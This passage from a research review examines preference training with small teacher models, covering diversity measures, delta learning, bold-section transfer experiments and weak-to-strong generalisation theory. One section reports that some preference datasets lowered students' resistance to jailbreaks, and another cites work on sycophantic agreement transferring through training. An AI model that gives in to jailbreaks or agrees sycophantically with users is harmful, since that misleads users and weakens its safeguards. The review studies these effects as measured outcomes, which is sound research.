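Deshpande and colleagues proposed a measure called Diversity Decile to control for length. They grouped 800,000 stories from the 7B and 8B models by word count, then divided each group into ten equal bands from least to most diverse, numbered 0 to 9. A new 100-word story is compared only with other 100-word stories. If it scores higher than 70% of them but not 80%, its Diversity Decile is 7. The gain from training is the change in the average decile.

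On this measure, the 13B student's vocabulary became more varied and the quality of its stories rose. This is better evidence of a gain than the raw scores, but only for variety of vocabulary within a story. Deshpande and colleagues didn't apply the measure to semantic distance. *A Penalty Goes a Long Way* (Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) addressed the same bias with a length-adjusted type-token ratio, which also measures variety of vocabulary.

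### Which gains exceed noise

The published t-tests, which check whether a difference is larger than chance would normally produce, cover Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo-2 7B but not the 13B model. A rough version for the 13B model is possible, because Deshpande and colleagues report standard deviations for several measures. If each model produced $n$ responses, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{(s_0^2 + s_1^2)/n}}$$

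where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the averages before and after training, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations. An absolute value above about 2 would be unusual if training had changed nothing. The table applies the formula to Diverse-NS.

| Measure for the 13B model | Change | Standard deviations | Responses per model | Approximate $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists: semantic distance | +0.0131 | 0.06, 0.06 | 100 | 1.5 |
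| Object uses: semantic distance | +0.0027 | 0.02, 0.02 | 150 | 1.2 |
| Stories: semantic distance | +0.0057 | 0.01, 0.01 | 70 | 3.4 |
| Stories: quality | +0.0019 | 0.01, 0.01 | 70 | 1.1 |
| Stories: length in words | +14.5 | 14.0, 18.0 | 70 | 5.3 |

These values are estimates from rounded figures and don't appear in *Diverse, not Short*. A reported deviation of 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the $t$ for story distance could be between about 2.2 and 6.7. The formula also treats the 70 stories as independent, although each prompt has ten of them.

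Of the diversity gains in the table, only the one in story distance clearly exceeds noise. Story writing is also the task closest to the training data. Some of the gain may come from length, because the distance measure tends to be higher for longer stories, and the increase of 15 words per story is even clearer than the gain in distance. The gain on word lists is more interesting, because the student never trained on that task and every list has ten words, but at $t = 1.5$ it could be chance.

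Deshpande and colleagues also had people and, in a separate comparison, five language models compare pairs of stories for diversity, but they don't name the model that wrote the stories in either comparison. The language models picked the Diverse-NS story over the untrained model's story in 53% to 75% of 350 pairs, depending on the judge. The lowest figure is close to what guessing would give. Both the people and the language models judged how varied the vocabulary, sentences and ideas were within each story, so neither comparison could show whether a model kept writing the same story.

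### The teacher's contribution

Deshpande and colleagues call the 7B model a "diversity teacher", but they didn't train a second copy of the 13B model on pairs it had written itself, a control that would isolate the teacher's contribution. The closest substitute is the gain in the two smaller models, which did train on their own pairs.

| Change after Diverse-NS | Llama 3.1 8B, own pairs | Olmo-2 7B, own pairs | Olmo-2 13B, 7B model's pairs |
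|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists: semantic distance | +0.0105 | +0.0159 | +0.0131 |
| Stories: semantic distance | +0.0066 | +0.0064 | +0.0057 |
| Stories: length in words | +16 | +10 | +14 |
| Word lists: distinct words | +0.0339 | +0.0188 | −0.0165 |
| Personas: occupations | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Personas: cities | +0.09 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

In the first three rows, the 13B model changed by about as much as the models that taught themselves. The simplest explanation is that the recipe produces these gains regardless of which model writes the pairs. That would still be useful, because a 7B model needs less compute than a 13B model to generate 400,000 drafts, but it would give no other reason to prefer a smaller teacher. The results for variety across responses are less consistent. The self-taught models gained more in distinct words and occupations, while the results for cities were mixed.

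The student also failed to pick up the teacher's variety on the measures where the teacher's lead was largest. Before training, the 7B teacher used far more distinct words across its lists than the 13B student (0.61 against 0.34) and invented far more occupations (0.52 against 0.19). After training, the student's distinct-word score fell and its occupation score rose by 0.01. The student closed about half the gap in the semantic distance of word lists, where the teacher's lead was small.

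This is less surprising given what the pairs contain. Every chosen story came from a prompt that required something different, and the teacher's ordinary way of writing appeared only in the rejected stories. DPO trained the student to favour the chosen stories over the rejected ones while showing it only the original prompt. The student therefore learned from a contrast created by the rewriting prompt, which is a case of delta learning, and nothing in that contrast trained it to copy the teacher's default behaviour. The change in story length fits this account. The 7B model's stories averaged 74 words, and training moved the student's average from 86 words to 101, further from the teacher's.

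A teacher therefore doesn't need to be more varied than the student, but it must follow the rewriting instructions well enough to make its second draft more varied than its first. The drafts must also differ in a way that the student's own writing can vary. If the 7B model's first drafts overuse openings that the 13B model rarely uses, training against them will do little. The two Olmo-2 models probably share many habits, which may be why the transfer worked.

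Training the 13B model on pairs from a teacher in another model family would test that explanation. Deshpande and colleagues released 3,000 pairs from Llama 3.1 8B along with those from Olmo-2 7B, so the test would take one more run of under four hours. If the Llama pairs worked equally well, shared habits would matter little.

A student trained on another model's preference data may also overfit that model's recurring templates, a risk that the student's own data avoids. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this happened in the experiments on new subject areas, where students' summaries became more alike. Online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on responses it generates itself, preserved more variety.

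The 13B experiment also has no repeated training runs, so its standard deviations show only how much responses from one trained model vary. A second run with a different random seed might have produced different averages, which matters more for gains of a few thousandths than for large ones.

### Later experiments

No replication of the 7B-to-13B result appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The closest later work on model-written preference pairs, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), varied the number of models that wrote the pairs, but it reported benchmark scores rather than the diversity of the student's output.

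A method that compares responses with each other produced a larger gain. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt from an instruction-tuned model and 16 from its base model, then had the tuned model rewrite the base model's responses in its own style, keeping the topic. They scored each response by its distance in meaning from the most similar other response to the same prompt, paired responses of similar quality, and marked the more distinctive one in each pair as chosen. The table gives the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench.

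| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DivPO | Samuel and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

DivPO didn't help any of the three models, although Lanchantin and colleagues reported large gains from it. The models here were trained on a broad set of open-ended prompts and tested on a separate benchmark, which is harder than inventing personas after training on the persona prompt.

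Samuel and colleagues also ran a control that the Olmo-2 experiment lacks. They trained Olmo 3 7B on pairs drawn at random from the same filtered responses, and it reached only 5.76 distinct answers, barely above its score before training. The gain therefore depended on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, not just on exposure to varied text. When they left out the rewriting step, the model reached 6.64.

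Response lengths stayed close to those of the original models, so brevity doesn't explain the improvement. But Llama's accuracy in following formatting instructions fell from 74% to 68%. Samuel and colleagues cite Diverse-NS but didn't test it, and they worked only with models of 4B to 8B. Their results are still relevant to choosing a teacher, because the new ideas came from the student's own base model.

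*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) provides direct evidence that the Olmo-2 7B teacher had itself lost diversity. The paper measures diversity by how improbable each new response is under a language model given the earlier responses. On responses of matched length, Olmo-2 7B's score fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. Deshpande and colleagues could have used the 7B base model as a more varied source of the same size, although its stories would have needed more filtering or rewriting.

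Only one later experiment varied the teacher's size, and its teachers were larger than the student. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) used an expert model to help produce preference data for teaching a smaller model several ways to complete tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. With a 122B expert, a 1.7B student's two diversity scores rose from 0.41 to 0.45 and from 0.49 to 0.52. With a 35B expert, the scores were 0.41 and 0.48, no better than before training, although the student's success rate still rose from 82% to 87%.

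## Controlled experiments on what a preference pair teaches

In the story experiment, the chosen and rejected drafts differed in several ways, including entropy, openings and quality. To find out what a student learns from a pair, a researcher needs to vary one difference and hold the prompts, the student and the training method fixed. Geng and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind and found that a student can move far beyond the level of a trait in its training data. However, they didn't measure diversity, and the trait they transferred most clearly is one that a program can count in a single response.

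### Counting bold sections

The trait was the number of bold section headings in a response. Geng and colleagues took prompts from a public instruction dataset and added a request to include bold sections. Llama 3.2 3B wrote responses under a stricter instruction that specified the exact number, and a program checked the counts. During training, the student saw only the looser request, much as the Olmo-2 student saw only the original story prompt. The student was a copy of the same model, so the experiment tests the effect of the pairs but not of using a smaller teacher.

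| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

SFT on responses with three sections lowered the student's average towards three. DPO with three-section responses chosen over two-section ones raised the average to 81.1, even though both responses in each pair had fewer sections than the student usually wrote. When both responses had the same number of sections, DPO made almost no difference, so the method doesn't add sections by itself. When the two-section responses were the chosen ones, the average fell to 1.1. The student therefore learned from the difference within each pair whether to write more or fewer sections, and it went well beyond the counts in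 the examples.

The same result shows that training can overshoot. In one sample response, the count rose from 5 to 89 because the model had put nearly every word in bold. The DPO loss has no target of three sections, so a student that has learned to favour bold text can keep lowering the loss after it passes three.

The training settings may have made this worse. Geng and colleagues divided each response's log probability by its length and tried $\beta$ at 5 and 10. For a 500-token response, a $\beta$ of 5 is then equivalent to 0.01 in the undivided loss. This is a tenth of the value in the story experiment, so it ties the student less tightly to the reference model. They also chose the settings that did best on held-out prompts. If "best" meant the most sections, their definition of quality in this experiment, this would have favoured settings that overshoot.

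SFT overshot too, with nine sections in the data and an average of 24.6 in the output. Geng and colleagues don't explain this, but a few runaway responses could have pulled up the average. The pairs with unequal counts all differed by exactly one section, so it's unclear whether training on a weaker contrast would have stopped at a useful number of sections.

### Pairs from weaker models

Geng and colleagues also studied pairs that differ in general quality, which can't be counted the way bold sections can. In a pilot experiment before the bold-section test, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models with scores from GPT-4. They removed every response from a model rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and trained two Llama models on the rest. In a further experiment, they had Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B each answer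 50,000 prompts. They then trained the 8B model on pairs in which its own answer was the chosen one. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Student and pairs | Before | SFT on chosen responses | DPO | DPO, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, weaker models' responses | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weaker models' responses | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

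In all three cases, imitating the chosen responses made the student worse, while DPO on the pairs made it slightly better. The weaker models in the UltraFeedback experiment weren't all smaller, since they included Llama 2 70B and Falcon 40B. The labels came from GPT-4, a much stronger model than either student.

The experiment in the third row avoids both problems. The two models belong to the same family, nobody judged the answers, and no chosen answer could be better than what the student already produced. The gain was only 0.4 points, and Geng and colleagues give no margin of error. The 1.1-point difference between the two orders is better evidence that the contrast mattered. The small model supplied only rejected answers here, which suggests that a small model with too little of a trait, or too much of a bad habit, could also be useful as a source of examples to avoid.

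### An 8B student and two small teachers

The largest experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model built on Llama 3 that had completed SFT but not preference training. The responses in the standard preference data for this model came from a pool of strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, but had one small model write all the chosen responses and the next smaller model in its family write all the rejected ones.

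| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Standard data | – | 63.0 |

Preference data from the best pair of small models worked as well as the standard data. Its 0.4-point lead means little, because Geng and colleagues kept the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers had done.

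Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the student on average, but the comparison varied widely across the eleven benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen scored 63.1 and the student rose from 31.2 to 42.6, which is ordinary learning from a better teacher. On IFEval, the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6 even though Qwen scored only 64.0. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses to open-ended requests. The student rose from 12.2 to 36.1, about twice Qwen's score of 17.8, and this accounts for more than a third of the gain in the average. The student therefore passed its teacher most clearly where the score depended on a judge's opinion of the writing, which is closer to a behavioural trait than a maths score is.

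The student didn't need to be from the same family as the models that wrote the pairs. The Qwen 3B pairs helped the Llama-based student more than the Llama pairs did, although Qwen 3B was also the stronger writer. Pairs from the same two Qwen models raised the SFT version of Olmo-2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's standard data raised it to 54.8. If diversity behaves like accuracy, these results make it less likely that shared habits explain the transfer between the two Olmo-2 models in the story experiment.

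### Choosing the larger model's answer

This recipe always marks the larger model's answer as chosen, without comparing the content of the two answers. The rule is often wrong about individual pairs. When GPT-4o judged pairs of Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, it agreed with the rule on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, about the same as the 63.4 from the rule. GPT-4o's labels also made the student's responses about 200 characters longer on one benchmark, probably because model judges tend to prefer long answers.

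The rule's accuracy depends on the task. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked it against known correct answers. These could distinguish between the two responses in only 18% to 24% of pairs, mostly because both responses were wrong in the rest. Among the pairs they could distinguish, the rule was right for 85% to 89% on agent tasks but only about 66% on reasoning tasks. In the same paper, the rule failed with ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to use search. Training Qwen3 8B on pairs that ranked the 7B ZeroSearch model's answer above the 3B model's lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points.

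Always choosing the larger model's response is probably the wrong rule for diversity. Smaller instruction-tuned models often give more varied responses, so the rule could train the student towards less variety. Reversing it would favour variety but also worse answers, and the reversed pairs in the Llama experiment lowered the student's score. A researcher who wants diversity therefore has to label each pair by the trait itself and control quality separately, as Deshpande and colleagues did.

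### How large the difference must be

Geng and colleagues then varied the size of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, with the larger model's response as the chosen one. To measure the difference for each pair, they had GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5 and subtracted the smaller model's average rating from the larger model's. They trained a separate copy of the Tülu student on each dataset.

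The student's average score rose as the contrast increased to about 0.55 rating points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. Once the model writing them was about as good as the student, using a better model added little, and DPO with a 3B model's chosen responses improved the student more than SFT on the 72B model's responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports that a strong contrast within pairs was critical to the gains from DPO.

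Three of the 21 datasets didn't fit the pattern:

- **Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B** helped less than the size of its contrast predicted. Qwen 1.5B scored 11 points below the student, while every other model that wrote chosen responses was about as good as the student or better.
- **Qwen 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B** made the student worse. Both responses were usually much better than the student's own, and during training the student's probability for both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were better than what it would have written.

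The harm seen with the two harmful datasets could also occur in trait transfer. If both drafts of a story are far more varied than the student's own stories, training against the less varied draft could make the student's stories less varied. A smaller teacher avoids this problem only if its rejected responses show no more of the trait than the student's own responses do.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, ran a similar experiment on reasoning. A 3B model generated every rejected solution to a set of maths problems, and each run used a different model, from 4B to 49B, to generate the chosen solutions. Their 8B student improved about equally on maths whichever model generated the chosen solutions. On science and programming, which the training problems didn't cover, it improved more when that model was stronger. As in the Tülu experiment, DPO with a 7B model's solutions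 as chosen and a 3B model's as rejected helped the student, while SFT on the 7B model's solutions hurt it.

Benchmark scores plateaued, but the count of bold sections rose to 81 after training on pairs that differed by only one bold section. A student can't do better than answering every question correctly, while the amount of bold text is limited only by the length of the response. Variety within a response is more like the amount of bold text, because a model can keep replacing common words with rarer ones even after the writing stops making sense. Deshpande and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they trained on only 3,000 pairs, constrained the model more tightly to the reference model, and required the chosen stories to be of good quality.

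### What the labels leave out

A preference label records which response is better but not why, so the student can learn from any difference that recurs across the pairs. Lee and colleagues tested whether correctness was the difference that mattered. They had a single 4B model write solutions to 3,500 maths problems, then paired the solutions into four datasets: correct preferred over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. The student's maths score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with each dataset. Correct over incorrect worked best, but even incorrect over correct gave a small gain.

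This suggests that the student also learned from how the solutions were written. Lee and colleagues found that pairs were generally most useful when the steps of the chosen solution followed from one another much better than the steps of the rejected one. Training on 5,000 such pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500. However, the four small gains may partly come from DPO itself. A run in which the chosen solution in each pair is picked at random would control for this, as the equal-count run did in the bold-section experiment.

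The safety tests by Geng and colleagues show that preference pairs may also teach a model something unwanted. The tests scored models by how often they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests.

| Preference data | Model that wrote chosen responses | Model that wrote rejected responses | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
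| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Standard data | – | – | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |

The Qwen 3B pairs, which gave the best benchmark average, also caused the largest loss of resistance to jailbreaking. They were the only small-model pairs whose chosen responses came from the model that was easier to jailbreak, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned from this difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because the student also lost eight points with the Llama pairs, whose chosen responses came from the model that was harder to jailbreak. Geng and colleagues attribute the general decline to the prompts, which all the datasets shared.

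Checking the teacher alone would have missed part of this risk. The 1.5B model was much worse than the student at resisting jailbreaks, yet using its responses as the chosen ones lowered the student's score by less than a point. For DPO, researchers need to compare the sources of the chosen and rejected responses and look for differences they don't want the student to learn.

### Vocabulary and the trained model's diversity

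One unlabelled difference in the small-model data is in diversity, which Geng and colleagues measured by counting the distinct two-token sequences across all the responses in each dataset.

| Preference data | Distinct sequences, chosen | Distinct sequences, rejected | Average length in tokens, chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 6.9 million | 5.9 million | 779, 1,041 |
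| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 5.1 million | 4.6 million | 777, 1,318 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 6.6 million | 5.1 million | 709, 777 |
| Standard data | 11.0 million | 10.9 million | 444, 441 |

In the Qwen 3B pairs, the chosen responses contained 30% more distinct sequences than the rejected ones, although they were shorter. The standard data showed almost no difference. Some of the gap may exist because the smallest models sometimes repeated the same tokens until they reached the length limit. A student could learn to avoid such loops without becoming more creative.

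The standard data also had far more distinct sequences than any of the small-model datasets on both sides of its pairs, even though its responses were shorter. It drew on many models, while each side of the small-model pairs came from a single model. The small-model data therefore had a contrast in favour of varied vocabulary but less variety overall. A test of the trained models could have shown whether the contrast or the narrower source has more influence on the student's diversity.

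Geng and colleagues evaluated the students on knowledge, reasoning, coding, instruction following and safety, but didn't run that test. The closest measurement comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Olmo 3 7B Think before and after DPO on delta-learning pairs. Variety in meaning fell on all eight of their open-ended tasks, including stories, while variety in word sequences rose on all eight. The table shows four of these tasks.

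| Task | Variety in meaning, before and after DPO | Variety in word sequences, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.240, 0.205 | 0.73, 0.83 |
| General instructions | 0.141, 0.118 | 0.61, 0.69 |
| Contested topics | 0.100, 0.089 | 0.72, 0.76 |
| News summaries | 0.090, 0.064 | 0.58, 0.63 |

This is what we would expect if the student learned a richer vocabulary from the chosen responses but didn't learn to give answers that differ more in meaning. The evidence is indirect, because Geng and colleagues counted vocabulary in a different set of pairs. Comparing the student before and after DPO also can't separate the effect of these pairs from the effect of DPO in general.

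A better comparison would be between copies of one SFT model trained on different pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) made this comparison with the delta-learning and GPT-judged parts of Olmo 3's data, but measured how often the models agreed with users. Repeating Karouzos and colleagues' measurements on two such copies would show whether delta-learning pairs reduce the diversity of a model's answers more than other preference data does.

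### From a count to a distribution

The bold-section result applies best to variety within a response. A program can score each story's vocabulary just as it can count headings, and the more varied story in a pair stays the more varied one throughout training. The experiment is therefore good reason to expect that pairs can raise this kind of variety beyond the teacher's level, and a reason to stop training before the student overshoots.

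Variety across responses is different because it belongs to the student's whole distribution. Suppose a student has four possible plots for a prompt, and DPO moves probability from the most common plot to a rarer one. With $p_l$ and $p_w$ as the starting probabilities of the rejected and chosen plots, moving an amount $\varepsilon$ changes the collision probability by

$$2\varepsilon\,\big(\varepsilon - (p_l - p_w)\big)$$

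Variety increases (the change is negative) only while $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the original gap between the two plots. It increases most when the two plots become equally likely.

| Probability moved | Rejected plot | Chosen plot | Other two plots | Collision probability | Effective number of plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 each | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 each | 0.34 | 2.9 |
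| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 each | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 each | 0.52 | 1.9 |

A student that overshoots here ends up with less variety than it started with, whereas overshooting on bold sections gives it too much of the trait. In the last row, the student has replaced one favourite plot with another. In real training, probability can also move to responses outside the pair, and pairs from many prompts may teach a general preference for unusual ideas, which wouldn't favour any single plot. Samuel and colleagues reported large gains on NoveltyBench, so a fixed set of pairs can raise variety across responses without overshooting this far.

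The example also shows why a label for rarity can go out of date. A response with three bold sections has more of them than a response with two, whichever model trains on the pair, but a plot is rare only relative to what the student currently writes, and successful training makes it common. This may partly explain why Lanchantin and colleagues got more varied personas when the model generated new pairs throughout training than when they used a fixed set. A small teacher could keep supplying new drafts with little compute, but the researcher would still have to sample from the larger student to find out which are rare.

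## What mathematical models predict about transfer and inherited error

Experiments with small teachers show that preference pairs can improve a stronger student, but they don't show when to expect failure or which of the teachers' errors to expect in the student. Several groups have studied these questions in mathematical models far simpler than a language model. In these models, when preference pairs compare the outputs of two teachers, errors that both teachers share tend to cancel. A student that imitates a single teacher's labels can filter out random errors, but it copies systematic ones. None of these results is about diversity, and most assume that each input has a correct answer, so applying them to a behavioural trait takes extra steps.

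### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

Geng and colleagues analyse logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. Each input is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a normal distribution. A model has $d$ weights, $\theta$, one for each number. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. One set of weights, $\theta^*$, gives the correct outputs.

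A model's accuracy then depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. If the cosine of that angle is $\alpha$, the accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, which is 100% at a cosine of 1 and 50%, the same as guessing, at a cosine of 0. Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.8, the chosen teacher 0.5 and the rejected teacher 0.3. Their accuracies are 79.5%, 66.7% and 59.7%.

Both teachers label the same inputs, and training raises the probability of the chosen teacher's label relative to the rejected teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, each step moves the student's weights in the direction

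$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

which is towards the chosen teacher and away from the rejected one. The part of $v$ that points towards the truth has length 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better of the two, however weak both are. The rest of $v$ is the difference between the teachers' errors, and it does harm if it points the same way as the student's own error. Geng and colleagues prove that training improves the student if

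$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

provided that $d$ is large enough and training stops at the right time. They label this condition C1. The subscripts 0, $c$ and $r$ stand for the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Each $e$ is a model's error, meaning the part of its weights at right angles to $\theta^*$ once the weights have been scaled to length 1. The angle brackets are a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The first term is the useful signal from the difference between the teachers, and the second is noise from their errors.

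In the example, the signal is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. The student's error has length 0.6. If the teachers' errors are at right angles to each other, the difference between them has length 1.29. The noise is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.29 ≈ 0.62 times the cosine between the student's error and that difference. Training helps only if this cosine is below about 0.12.

Random errors easily meet this condition, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.03. Geng and colleagues show that in more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student with 80% accuracy.

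However, the improvement may be tiny. As the student's weights move in a straight line along $v$, its accuracy rises and then falls. The table gives the student's accuracy in the example when the difference between the teachers' errors is at right angles to the student's error. These figures follow from the formula for $v$, but Geng and colleagues don't report them.

| Cosine between the two teachers' errors | Before training | At the best stopping point | After unlimited training |
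|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 79.6% | 54.9% |
| 0.9 | 79.5% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| 1 | 79.5% | 88.5% | 86.8% |

If the teachers' errors are unrelated, the student gains a tenth of a point, and it ends up worse than both teachers if training continues too long. If the errors point the same way, most of them cancel and $v$ points mainly towards the truth. This is a reason to take both responses from one model family, or from a single model, as Deshpande and colleagues did.

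The theorem's loss is simpler than the DPO loss. It has no reference model, and every pair keeps the same weight throughout training, whereas in DPO a pair's weight falls once the student orders it correctly. DPO should therefore slow down before it does as much damage as the last column suggests, although the bold-section experiment shows that it can still change the student far too much.

### Shared errors in one model family

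Different language models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. It was also higher for models of similar size and for more accurate models.

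Choosing a teacher from another family doesn't avoid the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

A large number of parameters therefore gives little protection by itself. Models that learned from much the same text probably make a limited number of kinds of error. With only 100 independent directions of error, the cosine between two random errors is typically about 0.1, close to the limit of 0.12 in the example.

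But shared errors don't necessarily violate condition C1, because C1 depends on the difference between the teachers. If both teachers in the example have some of the student's error, training helps as long as the chosen teacher has less than 0.15 more of it than the rejected teacher, measured as the length of each teacher's weights in the direction of that error.

| Student's error in the chosen teacher | Student's error in the rejected teacher | Noise | $\kappa$ | Effect on the student |
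|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.072 | Improves |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.096 | −0.024 | Gets worse |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.096 | 0.168 | Improves more |

In the first row, the shared error cancels, however large it is. In the second, training reinforces it enough to outweigh the useful signal.

This suggests that recipes that always choose the larger model's response should reduce the student's errors of the kinds that fade as models grow and increase those of the kinds that get worse. Low variety may be one of the errors that increase, because larger instruction-tuned models often give less varied answers. This prediction is inferred from a linear model, and nobody appears to have tested it on language models.

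The findings of Kim and colleagues give some reason to worry about the second row. A 7B chosen teacher is closer in size and accuracy to a 13B student than a 1B rejected teacher is, so it may share more of the student's mistakes. But they compared models in pairs, and the condition involves three models. A researcher could check the condition by taking the questions on which the two teachers disagree and counting how often each repeats the student's mistake.

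### The gain from disagreeing with a teacher

Other theorems cover a student that imitates the labels of a single teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied regression, in which a model predicts a number. The student picks, from all the functions it could learn, the one closest to the teacher's predictions. They proved that

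$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The teacher's and student's errors are their average squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between student and teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.41 and the misfit is 0.16, the student's error is at most 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25.

For example, suppose the correct answer is always $y = x$. The teacher predicts $x + 0.5$ plus a rapid wiggle with a mean square of 0.16, so its mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The student can only fit straight lines, and no straight line captures any of the wiggle. The closest line to the teacher's predictions is $x + 0.5$, which has an error of 0.25. The student therefore inherits all of the teacher's constant bias but none of the wiggle.

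Charikar and colleagues prove the inequality geometrically, treating the teacher, the student and the truth as three points. They assume that the truth is among the functions the student could learn, and that these functions form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. The student is already as close to the teacher as it can get. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would bring the student even closer to the teacher, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If the student can only approximate the truth or is trained on a limited number of labels, the result still holds with some added error.

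Researchers can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the misfit closely matched the student's actual gain. Similarly, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that across 12 teacher-student pairs of language models, the student gained more on tasks where its predictions differed more from the teacher's. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, which would leave the student less to gain.

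Similarity between teacher and student therefore reduces the possible gain when the student imitates labels, but when the student trains on preference pairs, similarity between the two sources of the responses makes the contrast cleaner.

Training a student on its teacher's labels also reduces the disagreement between them, which the student needs in order to outperform the teacher. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student classifier's loss can be lower than its teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, so a student that imitates its teacher perfectly gains nothing.

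They proved a similar limit for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the KL divergence between teacher and student is 0.01, the student's calibration error is within 0.2 of the teacher's, on a scale from 0 to 2. Calibration is closer to a behavioural trait than accuracy is, and a student that imitates an overconfident teacher closely enough must become overconfident too.

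### Which errors the student copies

In the straight-line example, the student copied the part of the teacher's error that it could represent. A large language model can represent almost anything its teacher does, so the order in which it learns matters more. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this order in linear regression. They ordered the directions in the student's feature space by how much the data vary along them. Training fits the high-variance directions first and fits more of the others as it continues.

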